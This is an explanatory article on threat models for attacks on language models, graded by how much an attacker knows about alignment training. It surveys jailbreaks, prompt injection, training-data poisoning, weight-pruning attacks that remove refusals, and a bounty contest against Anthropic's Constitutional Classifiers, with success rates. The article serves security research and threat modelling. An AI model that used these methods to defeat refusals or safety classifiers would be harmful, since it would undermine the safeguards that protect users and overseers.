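# Threat models graded by how much an attacker knows about alignment training

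## Safety training and the classical grades of attacker knowledge

In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows about the system, and can do to it. Researchers who test machine-learning systems by attacking them grade the attacker's knowledge with three labels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. Researchers developed these labels for spam filters and image classifiers, and now also use them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, which developers train to refuse certain requests. An attacker who doesn't have the finished model can still know a good deal about that training, such as the written rules, the method, some of the examples, or an earlier version of the model. So when a developer reports that attacks almost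 never succeed, readers learn little unless they also know what information the attackers had.

### How a language model learns to refuse

Every such system starts as a base model. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting how a text continues. This pretraining gives the model what *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes as broad linguistic competence and world knowledge. A base model has no particular disposition to help or refuse, so it may answer a question or continue with more questions like it. Alignment training comes later and makes the model follow its developer's rules, including by refusing harmful requests and ignoring instructions planted by outsiders.

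The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts together with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. For safety, the collection needs both harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with ordinary answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as

L = α Σ ℓ(h, r) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(b, a)

where h is a harmful prompt and r its refusal, b is a benign prompt and a its answer, and ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, which shrinks as the model comes to find the desired answer more probable. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A developer who raises it buys more refusal of harmful requests and may pay for it in usefulness.

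Harmless prompts in safety training data have to resemble the harmful ones, or the model learns to refuse for the wrong reasons. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on multilingual safety training, rewrote short harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same sentence frame, keeping the sensitive vocabulary where it still sounded natural. Without these additions, almost all the short task requests in the training data would have been paired with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse short requests.

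The next stage is preference training, which uses a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to do this directly from the pairs. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the contrast teaches a model which categories of request warrant refusal. Human-written refusals were improbable under the model, and training it towards them raised its refusal rate too far and made it forget other skills. Refusals generated by the model itself worked without these side effects.

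Many developers add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training raises the expected reward. The usual objective is the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from a reference version, to keep the model from raising its reward by writing gibberish. When the reward represents human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

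Safety data can be a small share of post-training data, as it was for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the datasets for every stage along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The SFT mix for the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model had about 2.27 million examples, of which about 89,600 (4%) came from the three sources listed under safety. In the preference stage (DPO), 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts (about 6%) were for safety. The RL stage had roughly 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and no safety category. The model's safety score still rose at each stage, from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after RL.

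The safety data consists of these prompts, responses and preference labels, which in this case are public. *WildGuard* (2024) describes one of the three sources, WildGuardMix. Its training set has 86,759 items, covering direct and adversarial prompts, both harmful and benign, with examples of refusal and compliance.

Besides the safety data, an outsider might know the recipe for alignment training, meaning its stages, their objectives and their order. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published a recipe from Amazon with eight consecutive stages, from SFT through several kinds of RL to RLHF. It starts with the stages whose rewards are hardest for a model to game and ends with the preference reward. They also complain that, with a few exceptions, developers still report their recipes thinly and leave out the details another team would need most. An outsider may know only the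 recipe or only the data, since a company may describe its method but keep its examples private, or train on public examples without explaining its method.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its training should make it refuse. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, adds that the attacker wants to succeed with little effort and wants the same input to work across many prompts, tasks and models.

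In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email, and hopes that the model will obey them against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant summarising a mailbox might read a message instructing it to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines prompt injection more broadly, as any attack that makes a model or application "treat attacker-controlled content as instructions", including attempts to extract its hidden prompt.

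The standard measure for both is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack achieves its goal. The two denominators can give very different numbers. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and each request succeeds exactly once. The ASR is then 10% per attempt and 100% per request.

The lifecycle survey lists an attacker's "access and knowledge" in a single column, which is common practice but a little unfortunate, because an attacker can have a lot of one and little of the other. Access is what an attacker can do, such as send queries, see scores, fine-tune the model or change its weights. An attacker might have read every safety example but only be able to type into a chat window, or might have downloaded the whole model without knowing what its developer trained it on.

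### The knowledge vector

The careful version of this grading is older than chatbots. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reviewed more than ten years of attacks on classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. Its scheme and the experiments below, which also concern classifiers, supply the concepts, but the success rates are for small image and malware classifiers and don't support any conclusions about language models.

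Biggio and Roli trace the first attacks of this kind to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Spammers misspelled "bad" words, which occur mostly in spam, and added "good" words, which occur mostly in legitimate mail.

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as a vector with four parts,

θ = (D, X, f, w).

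For a spam filter, D is the training data, a set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate. X is the feature representation, meaning the aspects of an email that the filter considers, such as which words occur in it. f is the learning algorithm and the objective it minimises, for example a linear classifier. w is the set of parameters learned in training, here one number per word. The filter adds up the numbers for the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum is too high. A hat on a letter means the attacker has only an approximation of that part.

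| Setting | Vector | The spammer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (D, X, f, w) | Has the emails, the word list, the algorithm and the weight of every word |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (grey-box) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Knows the word list and the algorithm; collects other emails and trains a copy |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learners (grey-box) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Knows the word list only; guesses the algorithm as well |
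| Zero knowledge (black-box) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Approximates all four parts, perhaps helped by the filter's responses |

A spammer with perfect knowledge can see from the filter's weights which words raise the spam score most and which lower it, and can calculate the smallest rewrite that gets past the filter. Biggio and Roli recommend this setting for worst-case evaluation, in the spirit of the security principle that the enemy knows the system. They call the result an empirical upper bound on the damage. The bound reflects only the attacks that somebody tried, so a better attack with the same knowledge could do more damage.

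In the surrogate-data setting, the spammer doesn't have the emails the filter was trained on, and so doesn't have the weights computed from them. But the spammer can collect spam and ordinary mail from a similar source, possibly get the real filter to label it, and train a surrogate filter, whose weights ŵ estimate the real ones. The spammer then optimises a message against the surrogate and sends it to the real filter. In the surrogate-learner setting, the spammer does the same with a guessed algorithm, perhaps a neural network where the real filter is linear. Biggio and Roli also include in this setting attackers who know the real algorithm but find it too hard to optimise against directly.

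Whether the message gets through depends on transfer, the success of an attack built on one model when the attacker uses it on another. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived three quantities that govern it. The first is how sharply the target's loss responds to small changes in the input. The second is how well the surrogate's gradients, the directions of change that raise its loss fastest, line up with the target's. The third is how stable the surrogate's loss is, since an attacker who optimises against a jagged surface tends to get stuck on a peak that the target's loss doesn't have. A linear spam filter's gradient is its list of word weights, so the surrogate's gradient lines up well if it gives roughly the same words positive and negative weights as the real filter, even if the exact numbers are off.

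Biggio and Roli caution against taking "zero knowledge" literally. Some papers had claimed attacks without any substantial knowledge of features, algorithm or data, but the attacker always knows what the system is for. Anyone trying to beat a spam filter knows that it learned from spam and legitimate mail, and that a message's content affects the verdict. An attacker who knew nothing about the features would not know what to change. In their example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program achieves nothing if the detector only examines what programs do when they run. The black-box vector therefore has a hat, which marks partial knowledge, on all four letters. Knowledge of the training data is partial at worst, because the task reveals the kind of data even when the examples stay private.

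The colour labels have always been used less consistently than the vector. Demontis and colleagues, who include Biggio and Roli, describe an attacker with (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), the surrogate-learner setting, and call it black-box, whereas it is grey-box in the earlier paper. The disagreement continues in work on language models. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the training data. In *SoK* (2026), a white-box attacker has the parameters, gradients and architecture but is not assumed to have access to the training data. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term "white-box" whether the attacker has seen the safety data. The vector also needs further entries before it fits alignment training.

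### What partial knowledge of the training data was worth

The FAIL model, introduced by Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) in *Technical Report*, describes attackers along four dimensions that can be varied separately. Features are the aspects of the input that the attacker knows about, Algorithm is the attacker's knowledge of the learning method and its parameters, and Instances are the labelled training examples the attacker has. Leverage is the set of features the attacker can change, so unlike the other three, it describes capability. For example, a spammer may know that a filter uses the age of the sender's account but be unable to change that age.

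They ran two kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained classifier. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds crafted examples to the training data so that the classifier misclassifies one chosen input. The table gives their results, in per cent, for attackers with different shares of the training instances. The middle column is the success rate the attacker measured on the surrogate.

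| Attack and attacker's data | On the surrogate | On the victim |
|---|---|---|
| **Evasion, handwritten digits** | | |
| All 50,000 instances | 80 | 80 |
| 70% of them | 93 | 18 |
| 80% of them plus similar ones, 50,000 in all | 96 | 19 |
| **Poisoning, photographs** | | |
| All 50,000 instances | 78 | 70 |
| 70% of them | 73 | 68 |
| 80% of them plus similar ones, 50,000 in all | 70 | 62 |
| **Poisoning, Android malware detector** | | |
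| All 85,148 instances | 50 | 50 |
| 10% of them | 69 | 27 |
| None of them, but 43,865 similar ones | 36 | 29 |

In the evasion experiment, the success rate fell from 80% to 18% when the attacker lacked 30% of the training set. The attacker had no way of noticing, because the attack appeared more successful than ever on the surrogate. Suciu and colleagues suggest that this can happen because a model trained on different examples has gaps in different places, so the attack aims at a gap that the victim does not have. The figure deserves some caution because it rests on 100 attacks against one small network, and earlier researchers had reported over 80% success for an attacker without the victim's full data. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how those researchers generated extra training examples, which brought their surrogate closer to the victim. On that reading, how an attacker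 uses partial data matters as much as how much of it they have.

The poisoning results suggest the opposite. Against the photograph classifier, lacking 30% of the training data lowered the attacker's success rate by only two points. Against the malware detector, an attacker with one tenth of the data still reached about half of the full-knowledge success rate, as did one with a large collection of similar apps that included none of the victim's own. More knowledge did not always raise the success rate. With photographs, the attacker who had 50,000 mixed instances did worse than one with 45,000 (62% against 69%), probably because the crafted examples depend on particular genuine ones that have to be in the victim's training set.

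Suciu and colleagues concluded that keeping training instances secret gives "limited resilience". Keeping features secret protected the malware detector much more. An attacker who knew 20% of the features succeeded 3% of the time, and one who knew 60% succeeded 12% of the time. How much a piece of knowledge helps an attacker evidently depends on the attack and the system, which is a good reason to state it separately for each.

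### Black-box studies that shared the training set

Most research on transfer never varied the Instances dimension. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, pointed out that the attacker in a typical study had no access to the victim's model but trained the surrogate on the victim's exact training data. They questioned when an attacker would realistically have a model's training set but know nothing about the model. They thought the reverse was more likely, since companies often discuss the types of model they use but rarely share their labelled data.

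Richards and colleagues tested how much the assumption mattered by training pairs of image classifiers on equally large datasets that overlapped by 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. They then measured how far an attack on one classifier reduced the accuracy of the other. On two datasets with a hundred classes, attacks tended to transfer better when the classifiers shared more data, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. On two datasets with ten classes, the correlation was only 0.32 for Fashion-MNIST and −0.43 for CIFAR-10. Richards and colleagues had no theory to explain the pattern, which meant that neither attacker nor defender could judge the danger from the amount of shared data. The results became far more regular with a modified attack that hid random classes from the surrogate during optimisation.

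Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, made the same objection after they tried to attack commercial systems and did not know what to train a surrogate on. For each of three image-classification tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they built one dataset from Google's image search and one from Bing's. They ran about 13,000 tests, varying the source, the architecture and the balance between the classes. A mismatch between surrogate and target on any of the three weakened the attacks, and a mismatch of architecture often made them nearly useless. They add that an attacker outside the laboratory does not know which of these mismatches apply.

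Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what each assumed. Among attacks that never query the target, the most explored setting was the generous one in which the attacker's data match the target's completely. The match is often easy to miss because the attacker in the study holds no data and downloads a ready-made model to use as the surrogate. If that model was trained on the same public dataset as the victim, the attacker still benefits from the victim's training data, and Suya and colleagues classify the attack accordingly. They found no published attack for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resemble the victim's. They consider that perhaps the most realistic case, since anyone can collect roughly similar data from the internet but hardly anyone can sample from a private training set.

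## What an attacker can know about alignment training

There is no standard scale for how much an attacker knows about a language model's alignment training. The grading here adapts Biggio and Roli's knowledge vector, and other researchers might reasonably divide that knowledge differently.

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge with four entries, which are the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. A threat model for alignment training can leave out the features, since a language model takes in text and anyone can write text. The other three entries are too coarse. The classifiers that Biggio and Roli discuss learn once from one dataset, while each stage of a language model's training has its own data and produces its own weights, and a developer can publish some of these and keep the rest private.

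Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) offer a finer division. *Can Open Be Too Open?* asks whether publishing more about a model makes it more secure. It classifies models by whether the weights, the data and the pipeline are open, and any combination is possible. "Pipeline" covers everything else an outsider needs to understand how the developer built the model, such as training code, documentation and sometimes intermediate checkpoints. They note that there is no consensus on what an open pipeline must include.

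Two changes make this scheme fit alignment training better. The first gives checkpoints their own entry, because they are weights that an attacker can run and attack directly. The second adds an entry for the written rules, which the scheme has no place for. Zingg and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude as fully closed models, but OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, both long documents about how their models should behave.

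### The seven components

The attacker's knowledge is then a vector with seven entries,

K = (S, R, D, θ₀, θ_c, J, θ).

Biggio and Roli used θ for the whole vector, but from here on it stands only for a model's weights.

| Symbol | Component | What it could offer an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| S | Written rules: a model specification or constitution | Shows what the developer wants the model to refuse, and where the exceptions are |
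| R | Recipe: the stages of alignment training, their objectives and their order | Lets the attacker train a surrogate in the same way |
| D | Safety data: prompts, responses and preference labels | Shows which topics, languages and phrasings the training covered |
| θ₀ | Base model: the weights after pretraining | Gives a starting point for a surrogate, and a comparison with the final model |
| θ_c | Intermediate checkpoints: weights saved during alignment training | Shows what each stage changed |
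| J | Reward model or safety classifier: a model that scores answers during training or labels text as harmful | Lets the attacker check which texts it scores as safe |
| θ | Final weights | Lets the attacker compute gradients, test attacks in private and alter the model |

As before, a hat marks an approximation. An attacker who has collected harmful prompts and refusals from public sources has D̂, and one who has trained a surrogate model has θ̂.

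An attacker can know one entry without knowing another, even when the two are closely related. According to Zingg and colleagues, the alignment stage of Apertus, an open Swiss model, used answers written by a model and scored partly by a language-model judge against a document called the Swiss AI Charter. An attacker who has read the charter knows S but may not know how the judge would apply it to a borderline answer. An attacker with a copy of the judge could find out by running it on that answer.

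The label "open data" does not show whether an attacker has D. Zingg and colleagues count a model's data as open if the developer has published a large share of it. They therefore place NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 in their fully transparent group, although NVIDIA lacks the rights to redistribute some of the data. The missing part could in principle be the safety data. By contrast, Locai Labs, a British company, released all the data it used to post-train its Jupiter-N-120B model. The base model's pretraining data is only partly public, but an attacker interested in alignment training would miss little.

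Published information can also be wrong. Training the same model twice on the same data gives different weights, and retraining a large model is very expensive. Zingg and colleagues conclude that outsiders have no practical way to confirm that the published weights came from the published data and pipeline. An attacker who downloads a dataset labelled as the safety data therefore has to trust the developer, as ordinary users do. If the developer left something out, the attacker has D̂ and believes it is D.

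### Knowledge, access and influence

K does not cover the attacker's access to the finished system or their influence on its training. Biggio and Roli also treated influence separately from knowledge.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly separates what attackers know from what they can do. For predictive systems such as classifiers, it lists six capabilities, including control over training data, control over source code and the ability to send queries. It adds that seeing the training data, code or parameters may be crucial for a stronger attack, even if the attacker can't change them.

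*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) compares two attackers who had the same access to language models but different knowledge of their training. The models were fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors, and the attackers tried to work out a statistic about that data, such as the share of female patients. Both attackers could only send prompts and read the answers. The black-box attacker had no other information. The grey-box attacker also knew the base model, the fine-tuning method and the number of training examples, and had a collection of similar conversations. In the experiment on patients' gender, the training set had 15,000 conversations and the grey-box attacker's collection had 14,791.

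The grey-box attacker used this knowledge to fine-tune a set of surrogate models, each on data with a different, known share of female patients. The attacker recorded how often each surrogate used certain words, trained a predictor to estimate the share from those word counts, and applied it to the real model. This worked particularly well when the model had learned only to produce the doctors' answers and the patients' sex was revealed mainly in their questions. When the model had learned to reproduce whole conversations, the black-box attacker did very well just by sampling many conversations and counting the female patients. These attacks target private information in medical data, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks, but they show that the value of the same extra knowledge can depend on how the developer trained the model.

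Attackers can differ in their access to a model's output, as in the two black-box settings that *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses to test defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In one setting, the model returns its text along with a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), while in the other it returns only the text. An attacker with the scores can see whether a change to the prompt made a forbidden answer slightly more likely, even if the model still refuses, whereas an attacker without them just sees another refusal. The paper follows the usual security convention that the attacker knows the system's design, so the two attackers differ in what the model returns to them.

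An attacker can influence training while knowing almost nothing about it. Zingg and colleagues describe an outsider who posts poisoned text on websites or forums and hopes that a developer will collect it for training. This attacker controls only a tiny fraction of the data and doesn't know whether or when that will happen. Zingg and colleagues also cite evidence that an attacker who knows how a developer filters its data can use that knowledge to write poisoned text that gets through the filter.

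### Why the grades are not a ladder

One attacker knows at least as much as another if the first has at least as much of every component. This rule ranks some attackers. For example, an attacker with the safety data and the final weights knows more than one with only the weights.

Other attackers cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose one attacker has downloaded a model's weights but has never seen its safety data, so K contains θ but not D. Another has the safety data but can only use the model through a website, so K contains D but not θ. Each lacks something the other has, so neither ranks higher. Attackers therefore form what mathematicians call a partial order, in which some pairs are unranked.

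The two attackers would probably work differently. The one with the weights can compute gradients and try millions of inputs without anyone noticing. The one with the data can look for what the training left out. For example, Zingg and colleagues point to earlier research that found jailbreaks succeed more often in languages that were scarce in training. An attacker with the data could count the examples in each language and pick the scarce ones, while the attacker with the weights would have to find those languages by trial and error.

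Each attacker could approximate what the other has. The attacker with the data could get θ̂ by fine-tuning a public base model on it, and the attacker with the weights could get D̂ by recording what the model refuses. But these approximations would not reveal the original weights or examples, and the earlier experiments on classifiers showed that the difference sometimes matters a great deal.

Many pairs of possible attackers can't be ranked by what they know. If each of the seven components is either known or unknown, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible attackers and 8,128 pairs of different attackers. One attacker knows everything the other knows in only 2,059 of those pairs, about a quarter. This count shows how much information a three-step scale loses, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers can be ranked, because it treats unlikely combinations the same as likely ones.

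The same structure appears in older work on malware. Šrndić and Laskov's *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* studied PDFrate, an online service that estimates how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. It graded attackers by whether they knew a lot or a little about the features (F), the training data (T) and the classifier (C), which gives eight combinations. An attacker with F and T can't be ranked against one with F and C, but both know less than an attacker with all three. In tests, an attacker who knew only some of the features lowered the median score of malicious files from almost 100% to about 33%. Knowing the type of classifier and having the training data lowered it further, to about 28%. Most of the drop therefore came from knowing the features, which hardly matter for language models.

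Access comes closer to forming an ordered scale. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) orders attacks by how much access they require, from typing into an application, to using a model's programming interface, to changing its training. This order helps someone decide which parts of a system to test, but it doesn't specify what the person typing into the application has read beforehand.

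Even where the order ranks two attackers, the better-informed one won't necessarily succeed more often. They could in theory do at least as well by ignoring whatever they don't need, but a particular attack method can make poor use of the extra information, as happened in one of the poisoning experiments by Suciu and colleagues.

### Conflicting uses of "white-box"

Papers from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether a white-box attacker has the training data. NIST and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* both include it. NIST's white-box definition also covers the architecture and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. NIST classifies an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data as grey-box. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain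 and Ansari, 2026) includes "training information" without specifying whether this means the data, the method or both.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines white-box knowledge as knowledge of the architecture, parameters and training data. It states that GCG, an attack that uses gradients to optimise text added to a prompt, needs this level of access. But GCG doesn't need the training data. Its gradients measure how the model's output would change if the prompt changed, and they depend only on the prompt and the weights.

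Other papers leave out the training data. Nasr and colleagues give a white-box attacker "complete knowledge of the target model", meaning its architecture, parameters, internal states and gradients. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) requires the weights and internal states. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that also process images and other media, does include the training or fine-tuning pipeline "in some cases".

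A third group of papers explicitly assumes that the white-box attacker lacks the training data. Krauß, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2025), in *TwinBreak*, assume an attacker who can read and change every parameter but has to produce their own data. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, assume that the attacker lacks the datasets used for pretraining and safety alignment, and consider this realistic. *Activation Surgery* (2026) describes an attacker who can overwrite a model's internal states while it runs and needs no training data.

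These attackers can still be very successful. Krauß and colleagues paired 100 harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar wording and content, then removed the parameters that responded differently to the two. Their attack succeeded 89% to 98% of the time across 16 models from five companies. Zhang and Sun used prompts from public datasets and suppressed certain patterns in the model's internal activity, with a success rate of up to 97.88%. In the notation above, both attacks used θ and D̂. Both papers describe the attacks as white-box, but they are grey-box under NIST's definition. "White-box" success rates from different papers could therefore easily refer to attackers with different knowledge.

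Definitions of a fully informed attacker may differ partly because of the field's history. Older definitions had to cover poisoning, where the contents of the training set matter directly. Most attacks on finished language models need only gradients or internal states, so researchers who work on these attacks naturally describe an attacker who has the weights as fully informed.

Papers also differ on where grey-box ends and black-box begins. Nasr and colleagues call an attacker who sends prompts and reads the replies black-box. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) calls an attacker grey-box if they can observe the model's responses but not its parameters, and black-box if they only have input access. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, likewise classify methods that refine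 an attack through repeated calls to the victim model as grey-box. They classify attacks as black-box if they use ready-made templates that work for many requests.

Papers also differ in what they assume a black-box attacker doesn't know. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) rules out access to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the training data and the alignment procedures. *Addition by Subtraction* rules out only access to the weights and internal states, so its black-box attacker could have read all the safety data. *Systematic Evaluation* tests open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, and justifies its assumption by noting that companies serve such models through online interfaces. The assumption fits an ordinary user of those services, but an attacker could also download the same model and study it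 directly.

### Hard cases

The table applies the grading to seven attackers. The entries are judgements about typical cases and would vary by company and model. Influence here means influence on the developer's own training, excluding text that anyone can post online.

| Attacker | S | R | D | θ₀ | θ_c | J | θ | Access | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider; closed model with published rules | yes | little | no | no | no | no | no | Queries | None |
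| Outsider; open-weight model with undisclosed data | varies | part | no | often | no | rarely | yes | Can run and change the weights | None |
| Outsider; fully open model such as OLMo | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | Can run and change the weights | None |
| Fine-tuning customer; closed model with published rules | yes | little | no | no | no | no | no | Queries and fine-tuning | None |
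| Hired labeller; closed model | part | little | part | no | no | no | no | Queries | Own labels |
| Insider on the safety-data team; closed model | yes | part | yes | no | no | no | no | Queries | Can alter the safety data |
| Insider with full authority | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Everything | Everything |

**A closed model with published rules.** Most researchers would call this attacker black-box. NIST's definition doesn't quite fit, because its black-box attacker knows nothing about how the developer trained the model beyond what queries reveal, and someone who has read the rules knows more than that. This extra knowledge is limited, since the public document might differ from the version used in training and may not explain how training turned the rules into examples or rewards. Even without such a document, an attacker can usually read the company's usage policy, which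 lists what customers may not do with the model. Verma and colleagues recommend that testers start from these policies when defining harmful behaviour, and an attacker could use them to get Ŝ.

**An open-weight model with undisclosed data.** Krauß and colleagues and Zhang and Sun assume that the attacker has the model's weights but that its training data is undisclosed, as is true of many current models. Zingg and colleagues list Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4, among others, as having open weights but closed data and a closed pipeline. They found no notable model with closed weights and either open data or an open pipeline. An attacker who has the data but not the weights will therefore rarely have downloaded the data from the model's developer. More likely, the data leaked, the attacker helped to make it, or the developer used a public dataset. Attackers can also recover some training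 data by querying a model, even a closed one.

**A fully open model.** OLMo comes closest to giving an outsider the whole vector. It is the only case in the table where an outsider has the intermediate checkpoints, which let researchers attack the model as it was at different points in training. Some gaps can remain even here. Zingg and colleagues point out that developers of open models often use text generated by other language models, which may be closed, and that a model can inherit traits from the model whose output it learned from. An attacker who can read all the generated text may still not know why the other model wrote it that way.

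Some companies let **fine-tuning customers** train a closed model further on their own examples without showing them the weights. These customers know exactly as much about the original alignment training as the outsider in the first row, but can do much more to the model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues count attacks that use "limited fine-tuning privileges" as white-box, which makes sense only if the label refers to access. The customers know every example used in the additional training, but that training doesn't count as influence in the table because it changes only their own copy of the model.

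Developers pay labellers to compare answers and mark the better one. A labeller sees a slice of the preference data and probably some instructions, which reveal part of the rules. Labellers can also influence the data, and Verma and colleagues name human annotation as a point where an attacker could poison it. A labeller chooses the labels but not the examples. NIST describes the reverse case, clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but someone else labels them. The labeller may never learn how large the dataset is, or whether the developer discarded their labels as unreliable.

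Papers use the word **insider** for people with very different knowledge. Hossain and colleagues mention insiders under both white-box and grey-box attacks, and the grey-box ones are insiders "with only limited authority". Krauß and colleagues name insider threats as one way for an attacker to obtain a closed model's weights. Zingg and colleagues define a malicious insider as a member of the developing organisation who has privileged access to parts of the pipeline and has to get past code review, data audits, access restrictions and tests before release. An employee on the safety-data team might know every example in that data but be unable to copy the weights. That employee cannot be ranked above or below a thief who has stolen only the weights. If the company later publishes the weights, the employee has both and knows more than anyone who only downloads the model.

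## Attackers who can only query the model

The least informed attacker can send prompts to a model, read its replies, and knows from public information that developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In the notation above, this attacker has Ŝ and R̂, rough ideas of the rules and the recipe, but knows nothing about the particular examples or weights. Biggio and Roli's warning against taking "zero knowledge" literally applies here too, because developers follow much the same broad plan of very wide pretraining and then narrower alignment training. An outsider can therefore guess where refusals are likely to be weak before sending any prompts.

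### Two guesses about safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) turned two such guesses into attacks. Their attacker used a chat interface, could not see the weights or training data, and could not change the system prompt or message history.

Wei and colleagues called one weakness competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can make a refusal unlikely by adding a harmless-looking instruction that is hard to follow while refusing. When they reversed the instructions in one of these attacks, GPT-4 produced no forbidden content on any test prompt, so the attack's success depended on the added instructions.

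The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than the safety data, so a model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. For example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered harmful requests written in a text encoding they had probably learned in pretraining. Wei and colleagues had no access to the safety data and inferred the gap from the models' behaviour.

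Wei and colleagues tested the attacks on 32 prompts taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testing, and on 317 others that both models refused when asked plainly. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the developers. The result on those 32 is more telling, because the developers had used such examples to inform their safety training. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and any on-topic answer counted as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

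Later papers have kept the two terms but treat them as hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the causes of successful jailbreaks as "insufficiently understood" and tries to define both patterns more precisely by identifying which domains of language each part of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, and reports supporting results. This makes sense, since a developer can include each known technique in the safety data but not every combination. However, a combination might also strengthen the pull towards helpfulness, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

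Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. The conflict between objectives would remain, and a larger model might learn even more that the safety data doesn't cover. They wanted safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the models they protect. A developer could attempt this by putting a separate classifier around the model. The classifier has no helpfulness objective for an attacker to exploit, and the developer can train it on many disguised versions of each request.

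### The Constitutional Classifiers contests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard of this kind from Anthropic. Its "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave in general. A language model generates examples of each kind, which Anthropic translates, paraphrases and rewrites in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on this material, one to screen prompts and one to screen replies as the model writes them.

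Anthropic tested a prototype with a two-month bounty programme. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 of those invited were active. They spent about 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total.

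The participants knew more than an ordinary user. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them and gave them the ten questions. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers had passed and let them try once more. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to that of the model without safeguards, no report passed on more than five. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result applies to a system too restrictive to sell.

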